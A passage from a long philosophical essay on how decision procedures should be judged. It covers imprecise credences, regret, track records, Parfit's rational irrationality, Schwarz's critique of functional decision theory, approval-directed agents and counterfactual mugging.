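In the discussion under *Winning isn't enough*, the researcher Lukas Finnveden asked whether this protection survives if the agent makes a new plan at every step. DiGiovanni answered that the agent must also exclude plans that are dominated from its earlier point of view, at least if it cares about being consistent over time. Some philosophers do not care about this consistency, because they treat a person at each moment as a separate decision maker.

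Finnveden also thought the "as if" result had more force than Clifton and DiGiovanni allow. If an agent's choices over a whole life avoid sure losses, some precise set of credences would recommend exactly those choices, and it seems reasonable to require that the agent find those credences plausible. Finnveden imagined a person who thinks the long-run effects of her actions are unknowable and works on animal welfare. She changes her plans drastically when she learns how shrimp are slaughtered, but not at all when she learns something that seems highly relevant to the distant future. It is hard to think of plausible credences that would recommend both reactions.

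DiGiovanni replied that the fitted credences are only a mathematical description of the agent's behavior. Suppose she finds every probability between 20% and 49% reasonable, and every probability between 51% and 70%, but nothing in between. Maximality would still let her bet at odds of 50%, but that would not make 50% a reasonable credence for her. The reply is consistent, but if no reasonable credence recommends a person's life as a whole, she can't defend it as a bet on how things might turn out and will have to defend it in some other way.

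### Regret in the long run

The second reading of "winning" is that a method performs well if its results approach the best possible results as the agent gains experience. Researchers in machine learning often measure this by regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what she would have earned by sticking to the best single act. If aₜ is the act she chose in round t and uₜ(a) is the payoff of act a in that round, her regret after T rounds is:

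R(T) = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

A learning rule passes the test if R(T)/T, the average regret per round, approaches zero even in the worst case the researcher allows for.

Suppose Dana plays Newcomb's game every day and has no theory about it. She tries each act ten times, then sticks with whichever paid better. One-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so her ten days of two-boxing cost her about $7,990,000 compared with one-boxing throughout. Averaged over 1,000 days, the loss is $7,990 a day, and over a million days it is about $8 a day. In a discussion of *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden 2019), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy says that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing in the repeated game, because one-boxing gets it the money.

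The calculation assumed that the predictions would have changed if Dana had always one-boxed, so it isn't a neutral way to settle Newcomb's problem. If we instead hold the contents of each day's box fixed, someone who one-boxes every day has a regret of $1,000 a day that never shrinks, and someone who two-boxes every day has none. The researcher Abram Demski, replying to Kosoy, wanted a notion of regret on which a two-boxer can regret not having been a one-boxer. Demski also asked about an agent who expects never to meet such a predictor again. Her choice can't affect any later rounds, so learning from repetition gives her no reason to one-box.

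Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, has to meet a different long-run standard. We can treat its probabilities as prices at which traders buy and sell bets on the statements. The method succeeds if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader may still make a very large profit before the prices improve, so we cannot tell from the criterion how good the probabilities are on any particular day.

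Clifton and DiGiovanni have two objections to using such results to guide their own decisions. One is that the results assume the agent can always try again. Suppose a building has two doors that lock behind anyone who goes through. One leads to a payoff of 1 every day forever, the other to 0, and nobody knows which is which. Either choice could be wrong, and a person who chooses wrongly has an average regret of 1 per day however long she lives. Tossing a coin only lowers the expected regret to one half per day. Machine learning researchers call the bad door a trap. Clifton and DiGiovanni think some decisions about advanced AI could have permanent effects like this, so nobody will get to try many strategies and keep the best.

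Their other objection is that a learner needs to see her results. They want to know, for example, whether a particular intervention on an AI system led to a catastrophe, perhaps long afterward. They can't observe that now, so they have to use proxies. Low regret on the proxies is useful only if the proxies are related to what they care about, and the convergence results don't show that relation.

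### Track records

People also defend a method by saying that it has worked before. Clifton and DiGiovanni discuss an argument that people who have done better than chance on hard geopolitical questions can also trust their judgments about which actions do more good, since the challenges are similar. The newcomer who one-boxes because the predictor has been right 100 times out of 100 reasons in much the same way.

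Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that a track record can be good evidence, but they deny that it can justify a method by itself. Going with your gut may work well for judging people's characters and badly for picking stocks. We can explain the difference with some rough psychology, and the explanation tells us where to expect the method to work. Even a forecaster who simply looks up how often similar events have happened has to decide which events are similar. In each case, the argument from past success depends on a belief about why the method succeeded. They think this leads to a regress:

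1. A method worked in past cases.
2. That is a reason to trust it now only if whatever made it work is still operating.
3. The belief that it is still operating needs a justification of its own.
4. If the justification is that beliefs formed in this way have turned out well before, we are back at step 1.

In their view, the regress stops only at a principle about how much weight to give different explanations before looking at how well those explanations have done. They cite Yudkowsky's point that past success can't justify even Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, without circularity. The hypothesis that the razor will stop working tomorrow fits the past equally well, and we reject it because it is more complicated.

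A critic later objected that next year's geopolitics will also be unprecedented in many ways, so anyone who trusts good forecasters about it is already extrapolating to unfamiliar cases. The critic saw no difference in kind between that and predicting the far future. DiGiovanni agreed that the difference is one of degree, but thinks the degree matters. We may understand next year's politics well enough to rank two policies, but we don't understand the next million years that well. Their argument therefore doesn't rest on the regress alone. The regress shows that track records need support from elsewhere, but how far a particular record extends depends on the details of the case.

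### Fit with intuition

Some people judge a decision rule by whether it recommends the right behavior. They might reject a rule that allows "the ends justify the means" reasoning, or one that leaves an altruist with no idea whether her efforts do any good. Clifton and DiGiovanni have often heard that their views about imprecise credences must be wrong because those views have the second implication.

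They reply that this looks like giving up consequentialism, the view that we should assess actions by their consequences. A consequentialist can use intuitions as evidence about which actions have good consequences. But if she rejects a rule just because it recommends, say, breaking a promise, she is treating promise-keeping as a standard in its own right. The same applies to someone who favors CDT because refusing to pay in a blackmail case like the termite letter seems like "winning". She may be right to refuse, but her intuition does not independently measure how well CDT performs.

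This objection seems narrower than the other three. Someone might treat her intuition about a case as evidence about which general principle is correct, much as a grammarian treats a sentence that sounds wrong as evidence about a rule, without claiming that a rule is rational because it gives the verdict she likes. Clifton and DiGiovanni also rely on intuition when they choose principles, and a critic could ask why those intuitions should count for more than intuitions about cases.

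### The principles they use instead

Clifton and DiGiovanni call a principle non-pragmatic if we accept it because "our philosophical conscience can't deny" it, whether or not people who follow it do well. They give six examples:

- **Indifference:** without any information, give equal weight to symmetrical possibilities, such as the six faces of a die.
- **Occam's razor:** give less weight to hypotheses with more fundamental entities or more complicated laws.
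- **Fit with the evidence:** give more weight to hypotheses that make our observations more probable.
- **Deference:** adopt the beliefs of someone who has much more information and reasons at least as well.
- **Imprecision:** if the evidence and the other norms don't pick out one credence, use a set of them.
- **Regularity:** don't assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that is logically possible.

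People rarely have the time or ability to apply these exactly, so Clifton and DiGiovanni also give rougher versions. A person might ignore two opposing considerations that seem about equally strong, or trust an expert's view over her gut feeling. If small, arbitrary changes to her assumptions greatly change her estimates, she might say it is indeterminate which option is better.

Someone who accepts enough principles of this kind can talk about winning again. If she thinks she should have precise credences, starts with more weight on simpler hypotheses and updates on her evidence, doing well by her terminal values means maximizing expected utility according to those credences. Someone who accepts the imprecision principle will have a different standard. Clifton and DiGiovanni favor suspending judgment when the other norms don't give an answer. They don't claim there are objective facts about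 which principles are correct. They compare the choice to ethics, where people can reflect on their values without believing in such facts.

A reader of the essay complained that the pragmatic principles seemed to be about what to do and the non-pragmatic ones about what to believe, which left unanswered how to make good decisions. All six examples do concern belief. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could accept all six, agree that the predictor is right 90% of the time, and still disagree about how many boxes to take. Clifton and DiGiovanni say that further principles are needed to turn beliefs into a standard for decisions. Those principles would have to settle the choice between CDT and EDT.

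### Whether anyone disagrees

Another reader said the essay seemed to argue against nobody. This reader knew of no one who thought avoiding dominated strategies was enough to tell us what to do, and asked for quotations. Clifton replied that the essay only calls such arguments a widely used way to defend norms of rationality, which is true. DiGiovanni pointed to several comments by people who rejected imprecise views because of what those views imply about altruism. Another commenter traced the essay to the way Yudkowsky and Soares write about FDT, as if one decision theory were objectively better than another because it wins more.

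The complaint is fair about sure losses, where the essay's opponents mostly agree with its conclusion. It is less fair about the general claim, since Yudkowsky, Soares and Greene do judge decision theories by how well their users do. Clifton and DiGiovanni could cite Greene's premise that rationality should not be a hindrance as an example of their own point, because the premise is a substantive assumption rather than a result of measuring performance.

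A third reader thought "winning" was loose enough to include fitting the evidence and taking good advice, in which case the non-pragmatic principles might just be ways of winning. The authors replied that this looseness is part of the problem, and that the essay considers several more precise meanings and finds them inadequate. They told the reader who had asked about making good decisions that deference is non-pragmatic because it assesses a person's beliefs by how they relate to an expert's, not by how well they perform. Someone who defers to experts because it tends to have good results is relying on a principle about results, and her deference follows from that principle.

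Some philosophers defend these principles by their results. *Deference principles for imprecise credences* (2025) derives rules of deference from the assumption that we defer to people whose beliefs we think lead to better decisions. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Random*, discuss a theorem that scientists who follow Occam's razor retract their opinions less often and sooner than their rivals. For example, a physicist who always says that there are as many kinds of particle as she has seen so far changes her mind once for each new kind. A rival who announces an extra kind before seeing it may have to withdraw the claim when none appears, and reinstate it if one turns up later.

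The theorem avoids the circularity Yudkowsky describes, because it doesn't assume that the world is simple or that the razor has worked in the past. But its measure of success is the number and timing of retractions, which few people value for its own sake. A scientist who wants true theories, or an altruist who wants fewer catastrophes, would still need a reason to think that fewer retractions help her get them. The derivation for deference has a similar gap, since it relies on a prior view about whose beliefs lead to better decisions.

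### Advice to a friend

Finnveden's main challenge was that avoiding dominated plans might be a stronger requirement than Clifton and DiGiovanni suppose, even for someone with very imprecise credences. For example, a friend plans to give $1,000 to AI alignment research and asks for your advice. He will give $2,000 if you say the research is good and nothing if you say it is bad. You have no idea whether such donations do good overall. You can look into the question first, and you expect a 50% chance of finding a small consideration in favor and a 50% chance of a small one against.

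Let v be the value of a $1,000 donation before you look, and suppose v could be anything from −100 to 100. A favorable finding raises the value by 1 and an unfavorable one lowers it by 1.

| Plan | After a favorable finding | After an unfavorable finding | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | v + 1 | v − 1 | v |
| Always recommend it | 2v + 2 | 2v − 2 | 2v |
| Always advise against it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
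| Follow the finding | 2v + 2 | 0 | v + 1 |

You can't say whether recommending the donation is better than advising against it, because that depends on v. But following the finding beats saying nothing by 1, whatever v is. On average your friend gives the same amount either way, and following the finding moves the money to the cases where it does slightly more good. So an agent who is clueless about the donation can still rule out staying silent. Finnveden wondered whether something similar holds more widely. If so, someone who is clueless only because she can't weigh many conflicting considerations may not be free to give up on influencing the long-run future.

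DiGiovanni accepted the comparison between the two plans but doubted it would often matter. The table compares two things you might do after looking into the question, but it doesn't compare looking into it with spending the afternoon on something else. Your research could have many side effects. Your friend's extra donation would also have side effects, so a finding about alignment research in general may not tell you whether his donation does more good.

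The result also depends on the chance, q, of a favorable finding. Following the finding beats saying nothing by v(2q − 1) + 1. When q is 50%, the first term is zero and the difference is 1. If q could be as low as 40% and v as high as 100, the difference could be −19, and the two plans are no longer comparable.

Another commenter, vivek s, later tried to remove the side effects by supposing that the research takes five seconds and that its other effects cancel out. The commenter thought this exposed a contradiction, because the two plans seemed both comparable and incomparable. DiGiovanni pointed out that the incomparable options were the unconditional recommendations, and the commenter agreed that there was no contradiction. Finnveden's case therefore seems to work when the probabilities are precise and the side effects are small. How many real decisions meet those conditions is an open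 question.

### Simulated altruists

After *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni developed the argument that we know too little about the possible consequences of our actions to say which ones are better for the world overall. dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tested the practical side of this by simulation, in an essay and code that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote and dan.pandori checked. The simulated agents could repeatedly choose one of ten projects, about half of them harmful, or a safe option worth nothing. They got noisy feedback on the projects they tried. Over 500 steps, averaged over 300 runs, they earned the following:

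- An agent with precise credences earned about 661.
- An agent with imprecise credences who picked at random among the permissible options earned about 670.
- An agent with the same imprecise credences who chose the safe option whenever she couldn't rank the projects earned 0, because she never tried one and so never learned anything.

When the simulation had a single choice and no feedback, acting on a precise guess did no better than tossing a coin. So in feedback-rich settings, the whole loss in performance came from defaulting to inaction, not from imprecise credences. DiGiovanni replied to the essay that the argument had never been an argument for inaction. If two options are incomparable from an impartial point of view, a person can choose between them for other reasons, such as loyalty or fairness.

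A third model in the essay compared two policies over T steps. Staying at home earns 1 per step. Exploring an unfamiliar field leads, with probability p, to a project that earns 2 per step, and otherwise loses 50 and one step. Exploring is better if p is above 51/(T + 51), which is 34% for 100 steps and 9% for 500. With 500 steps, an agent who can only say that p is between 15% and 90% should therefore explore, because the whole range is above 9%. dan.pandori took this to show that policies can be comparable when single acts are not.

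DiGiovanni accepted that exploring does better for some number of steps T but objected that we don't know T. With these numbers, an agent with only 100 steps would lose about 28 on average by exploring if p were 15%. If she can't rule out either horizon, exploring is not better on all of her credences. DiGiovanni also argued that learning something new about a field is much easier than learning everything that could reverse the verdict on it. The simulation can show which policy gets more value because it assigns each outcome a known value, but it can't show that the feedback people get in real life is a good guide to what they care about.

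### Critics who keep imprecise credences

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026) that it drew 76 essays and that the judges, including Clifton and DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds.

Thornley won with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which uses the reasoning behind the street trader's maps. If an action is not the best on any probability in the agent's set, some random mixture of other actions is better on all of them, so the agent has reason to reject it. Thornley argues that people can sometimes identify such actions, and can also identify actions that are uniquely best on at least one probability, which no alternative beats on every probability.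 Thornley proposes avoiding the first kind and choosing one of the second. Under this rule, the trader should not sell maps but may sell umbrellas, ice cream or newspapers.

Clifton found this interesting but thought that being best on one set of credences was very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one set of credences and terrible on another, on which campaigning for a pause is best. Clifton would not let that kind of support override other plausible moral views. The exchange shows that dominance can rule out more than it first appears to, at least for agents willing to randomize, but it still leaves the trader with three very different stalls to choose from.

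In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding questions maximality. Under that rule, a single probability assignment that ranks two actions differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into no preference. Vinding thinks preferences should come in degrees. One formula in the essay divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' expected value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If one action's expected value ranges from −10 to 90 and another's from −20 to 20, the midpoints are 40 and 0, and the first action is better to degree 40/(50 + 20), or about 0.57. Clifton worried that the endpoints of these ranges are too vague for anyone to calculate such a number in practice.

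Clifton later proposed bracketing, which means basing decisions on the consequences we are not clueless about. Suppose a donation will clearly help one child, but its effects on everyone else are impossible to assess. Under one version of bracketing, we consider how the donation affects each person separately, set aside the people for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the rest. DiGiovanni came to favor this version more after reading a competition essay that defended it. The essay first argued that our reasons to help people come from individual people, and only then worked out which choices that view would recommend.

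DiGiovanni still doubts that bracketing will tell altruists what to do. A donation to prevent malaria probably benefits some people in the far future and harms others, and we can't tell how those effects balance. In *Cluelessness*, a summary of the wider argument, DiGiovanni admits to being relatively confused about the standard by which people with limited knowledge should judge their actions, and asks critics to focus on that question.

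## The view that choosing well and designing a good chooser are separate questions

Suppose a metric had none of the faults that Clifton and DiGiovanni describe and counted exactly what an agent cares about. We could use it to find out which decision procedures serve her best, but some philosophers deny that we could also use it to identify rational choices. They agree that one-boxers win more on average, and infer that it is better to be a one-boxer. They consider it a separate question whether somebody already facing the boxes should leave $1,000 behind.

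The distinction is familiar from ethics, which separates a criterion of rightness, an account of what makes an act right, from a procedure for deciding how to act. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and also that people who try to work this out before every act produce less happiness than people who follow a few simple rules. She then has a utilitarian reason to follow the rules. Similarly, an account of what makes a choice rational may imply that an agent should have, or build, a decision procedure that sometimes produces irrational choices.

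### Parfit's rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines the Self-interest Theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. He points out that someone who is never irrational in this sense may have a worse life than someone who sometimes is. For example, a stranded hitchhiker who is never irrational in this sense can't get home by simply deciding to pay the driver later, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do.

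Another example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. She often works until she collapses and is then depressed for a time. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. If happiness is what counts, her overwork is irrational, but it would also be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that causes it.

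Parfit bases his most extreme case on an idea of Schelling's. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If the man opens it, the robber may kill them all anyway so nobody can describe his car. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then begs the robber to kill the children, giving his love for them as the reason. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave. Parfit says that it was rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is irrational.

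Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. He replied that the man's crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the acts are no longer needed to convince him. When the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he achieves nothing, yet on Gauthier's view the act is still rational.

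In Parfit's other test case, one of two people on a desert island has a bomb, always carries out his threats, and uses them to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly and reliably ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the former slave to refuse and die.

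Under Gauthier's revised rule, the former slave could hand over the coconut, because learning to ignore threats has turned out to make his life worse. Parfit changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the former slave's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been good for him on the whole, so by the same rule he should still keep the coconut and be blown up. Gauthier could say that a disposition must be useful at the time of acting. But then he could no longer defend keeping promises in general, because being trustworthy helps people to make agreements and may be only a burden when they have to keep them.

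Gauthier also argued that if a policy is rational, the acts it requires can't be irrational. Parfit answers that the policy succeeds because of the disposition, and that the harmful acts are unwelcome side effects. *On the Rationalist* rejects a similar inference from intentions to acts. You can benefit from intending to do something you would rather not do, but the intention is not a promise to yourself that you must keep.

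A follower of FDT who refuses to pay after a blackmailer's rare mistake is much like the man with the coconut. If Parfit is right, she is making a terrible choice even though her disposition is excellent.

### Schwarz's criticism of functional decision theory

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes this kind of objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose paper he had refereed for a philosophy journal. In his main example, a blackmailer knows of an indiscretion of yours that would ruin you if it became public, and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. You will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anybody.

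FDT recommends refusing, as in the earlier blackmail case, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed and do better on average. Schwarz thinks this average is irrelevant to someone who has already received the threat, since she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He likewise thinks that, in the transparent boxes case, it is better to be someone who leaves the $1,000 but rational to take it.

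Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also agrees that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. In reply to a commenter, he suggests that it is somewhat better to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. By that test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better, since they pay the $1 and take both boxes. He doesn't claim he can prove this test is the right one.

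Another commenter reported a defense of FDT according to which a blackmail victim can't assume she is real. She might be the imagined victim in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing would prevent the blackmail. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz accepts that we can also ask which rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. But he denies that FDT is built to answer that question, and gives an example he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, though he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them.

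An engineer who wanted this man's life to go well would have no reason to make him choose that way, because his own decision procedure has no effect on what his father did. FDT takes into account what would follow if FDT in general recommended something else, which goes beyond the effects of one agent's disposition. A commenter argued that followers of FDT still do better because they are more likely to exist, but Schwarz couldn't see a meaningful statistical sense in which they do.

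### Shlegeris, Christiano and a reader sympathetic to CDT

In an online question-and-answer session, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris why academic experts were so skeptical of theories like FDT. Shlegeris worked at the time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had developed several such theories. He had read Schwarz's criticisms and found them unpersuasive. He guessed that academics were less interested in which theory would lead to good results if somebody built an intelligent agent to follow it.

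Shlegeris had partly come to accept a diagnosis by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. It appears in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript of a passage left out of the main recording of his 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin. Christiano separates the dispute between CDT and EDT from the dispute over whether to choose policies without updating on what one has seen. He thinks the second is largely about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right". He hopes nobody would recommend building an AI that uses CDT. Even causal decision theorists wouldn't, he says, because building one has bad consequences. He thinks most of them would also accept that a person who could stop doing what CDT calls right ought to stop.

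Christiano draws a rough rule for his own life from this. When making a decision, he considers both its direct consequences and the consequences of other people having believed he would make it. For example, telling a secret might do some good, but nobody would have confided in him if they had expected him to tell it. He also thinks part of the disagreement may be about facts. He suggests that a hitchhiker deciding at the cash machine whether to pay might be inside the head of somebody who is reasoning about him, a possibility Schwarz dismisses.

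Shlegeris wondered whether skeptics really agreed that nobody should build an agent that follows CDT. A reader sympathetic to CDT answered yes, at least for themselves and a few like-minded acquaintances. Academics usually treat CDT as a claim about which choices are rational. Someone can accept this claim without wanting an AI that always makes those choices, because building a different AI may have better effects.

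For example, suppose an engineer who accepts CDT can install one-boxing or two-boxing before the predictor examines her system. Her choice affects the prediction, so one-boxing earns $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000. She installs one-boxing, though she believes the system will choose irrationally whenever it leaves the $1,000 behind.

Another participant, who defended MIRI's approach, doubted that the two sides were asking different questions. They argued that a good decision in a brain should also be a good decision in a machine, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. The reader agreed, and explained that the distinction was between a claim about rationality and a process for making choices, a distinction that applies to people as well as machines. But the same participant said that MIRI cared mainly about the criterion, and Yudkowsky and Soares do present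 FDT as a theory of rational choice. Christiano may therefore have described a way to reconcile the two sides more accurately than he described their disagreement.

### Whose values the score serves

A person who changes her own dispositions usually has to live with the results. An engineer scores a procedure by what she wants, and the agent she builds may want something else.

Suppose a company owns both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000. The players are robots that care only about their own winnings. Whatever one robot does, the other raises the company's total by $999,000 by cooperating, but reduces its own winnings by $1,000. The company therefore has an excellent reason to program the robots to cooperate, and it doesn't need FDT to see this. But the company's profits are no evidence that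 cooperating serves the robots' own ends.

A designer can also choose what the agent cares about. Schwarz suggests changing that and leaving CDT in place. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses. If she counts her clone's years as much as her own, the total is two years if both stay silent and ten if either or both confess.

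| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes much better, so a follower of CDT can stay silent. Likewise, a man too proud to submit to blackmail will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone.

Schwarz would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care about other people. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, accepts this sort of excuse from someone deciding what to program into an AI, but not from someone defending a theory of ideal rationality, which has to be right about unlikely cases too.

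Changing an agent's values makes its performance harder to score. If a blackmailer makes a mistake and the proud man refuses to pay, the man is ruined. A designer who wanted to protect his reputation would count this as a disaster, but the man got the outcome he wanted, because he preferred ruin to submission. A claim that agents like him "do better" therefore has to specify whose values we are using to judge them.

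### Approval-directed agents

An engineer may score an agent's acts and have it seek high scores, instead of installing a decision procedure directly. The way she scores the acts then affects which decision theory the agent follows. Christiano proposed a design like this, which he calls an approval-directed agent. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains it with an agent called Arthur, who acts only in ways that look good to both him and his overseer, Hugh. The quality of Arthur's decisions therefore depends on the less able of the two.

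Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies a simple model in which the agent makes one choice and the overseer then estimates how good the result is. Let U be the value of the result to the designer, a the agent's act, and o whatever the overseer observes afterward. The overseer can calculate the score in either of two ways:

- EDT: score = E[U | a, o]
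- CDT: score = E[U | do(a), o]

In the second formula, do(a) means setting the act by intervention, as in Pearl's calculus. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected score, and it can calculate that score using EDT or CDT.

Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem and the overseer sees how much money it wins. Both formulas then give the same score, the amount won, so the overseer's decision theory doesn't affect the agent's choice. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes because this adds $1,000 to the score whatever the opaque box contains. An agent that follows EDT takes only the opaque box because doing so is evidence of a higher score.

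Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes. An overseer who uses EDT scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An overseer who uses CDT and starts with a 50% credence that the opaque box is full scores them at $500,000 and $501,000. The agent's act causes its score, so both CDT and EDT agents will pick the higher-scoring act if they know how the overseer works.

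| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer uses EDT | Overseer uses CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winnings | EDT | One-box | One-box |
| The winnings | CDT | Two-box | Two-box |
| Only the act | EDT | One-box | Two-box |
| Only the act | CDT | One-box | Two-box |

When the overseer who accepts CDT sees only the act, she agrees that an agent that took one box has probably won $1,000,000, so her most accurate estimate of its winnings is EDT's $900,000. But if she scores accurately, the agent will learn to one-box, which she thinks is a mistake. She can either report the results accurately or guide the agent toward the choice she considers rational. People usually expect a performance metric to do both, but in this case she can't find one number that does.

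According to Oesterheld, a designer who wants the overseer's judgment about decision theory to prevail should have her assign scores before she sees any results, though the scores will then be less accurate and the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer looks at both the act and the results, the designer has to make sure that the overseer and the agent use the same theory. The model assumes that the agent has already learned how its world works. Oesterheld leaves it to future research to determine which theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

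### Whether a standard that nobody adopts is idle

Gauthier proposed a test that a theory like CDT seems to fail. As MacIntosh (2022) explains it, the correct theory of rationality is the one that best advances the aim of rationality when we obey it. It is hard to see the purpose of a standard that its supporters wouldn't build into an AI or adopt themselves. The participant who defended MIRI's approach made a similar complaint. A disciplined follower of CDT who prepares in advance will one-box in the same problems that causalists use to argue for two-boxing. Praising CDT might even make it harder for people to make the change that CDT recommends.

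Parfit would answer that such a standard does guide the choice of which disposition to adopt. Under the Self-interest Theory, the robber's victim should take the drug, and Kate should keep her ambition. Gauthier's view has the same implications, so someone choosing a disposition could use either theory. The theories differ only over whether the acts that follow from the disposition are rational. Similarly, the engineer who installed one-boxing used CDT to work out what to install.

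A theory could imply that people should stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing and denies that this shows it to be false. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. The belief would then be useful but still false. Parfit also reports a dilemma suggested by Shelly Kagan. If the Self-interest Theory is true, any theory that contradicts it is false. If it is false, its implication that people should believe another theory does not support that theory.

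Kagan's dilemma works against people who argue for FDT by pointing out that followers of CDT would abandon CDT, but not against Greene, who judges theories by results from the start and never relies on CDT's advice.

The standard also applies to people who have had no chance to prepare. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to one-box if you can do so before the prediction. But someone who has bound herself is only carrying out a plan when the boxes arrive, not making a decision. Someone who meets the predictor without warning still has to decide, and advice about the disposition she should have adopted beforehand doesn't help her.

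The participant who defended MIRI's approach asked what makes a standard correct, if not its usefulness. The reader sympathetic to CDT appealed to the attractive principles that a correct standard wouldn't recommend abandoning itself and that it is never rational to do what will definitely make things worse. No standard can satisfy both in every case. The reader gave more weight to the second but had only intuition to support this. Another participant suggested that there may be no correct standard, just as no voting system has every property we would like.

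The reader had considered that possibility in an earlier essay, *Realism and rationality* (Garfinkel 2019). The essay compares people who deny that there are facts about what we should do, but still argue about the right decision theory, to atheists who eagerly join theological debates. The people arguing about decision theory could drop the argument and just ask which agents to build.

Separating the two questions wouldn't avoid the disagreement between CDT and EDT, because installing a procedure is also a choice. Suppose an engineer can install her system's procedure only after a predictor has guessed, with 90% accuracy, which one she will install. If she accepts CDT, she installs two-boxing, because it adds $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. If she accepts EDT, she installs one-boxing, because doing so is evidence that the box is full. The reader at first expected rival theories to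 agree on most questions about AI design, but became less sure as the discussion went on.

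## From which moment, and by whose beliefs, performance is judged

An engineer who accepts CDT installs one procedure before the predictor has made its guess and a different one afterward, although her aims and her theory haven't changed. Anyone who ranks decision procedures by their users' results also has to choose a moment to score from, because the average result depends on what the scorer treats as still undecided. Supporters of the results view usually score from a point before the agent has learned which situation she is in (the ex ante perspective), while their critics score from the moment of choice.

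### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which almost the only thing in dispute is the moment from which to judge performance. Omega, an honest being that can predict you perfectly, says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again.

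Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Once you know the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and gets you nothing. The two scores still rank paying and refusing differently if Omega is right only 90% of the time, because people who pay then average $4,450 and people who refuse average $500.

*Counterfactual mugging*, a page on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, says that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. It adds that even CDT would seem to recommend paying if Omega kept coming back, because paying now could raise the chance of a prize next time. Nesov rules that out by making the offer unique. He also rules out an appeal to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which some other version of you might see heads, by stipulating that the coin lands tails in practically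 every branch and that you don't care about the others.

A reader offered a more familiar version. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Two other readers agreed that they would owe him the money, but people disagreed about whether the cases are alike. In the lottery case, you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and he may do you similar favors again. He might also have given you the winnings even if you would never have repaid him.

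An agent who chooses policies instead of acts won't necessarily pay in counterfactual mugging. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted online, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case where an agent who evaluates policies using everything she knows would choose differently from one who evaluates them ignoring what she has observed. Demski suggested counterfactual mugging. The first agent gives tails a probability of 1, so the policy of paying is worth −$100 to her. The second still gives tails a probability of one half, so the same policy is worth $4,950 to her.

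### Whether the average is still what she values

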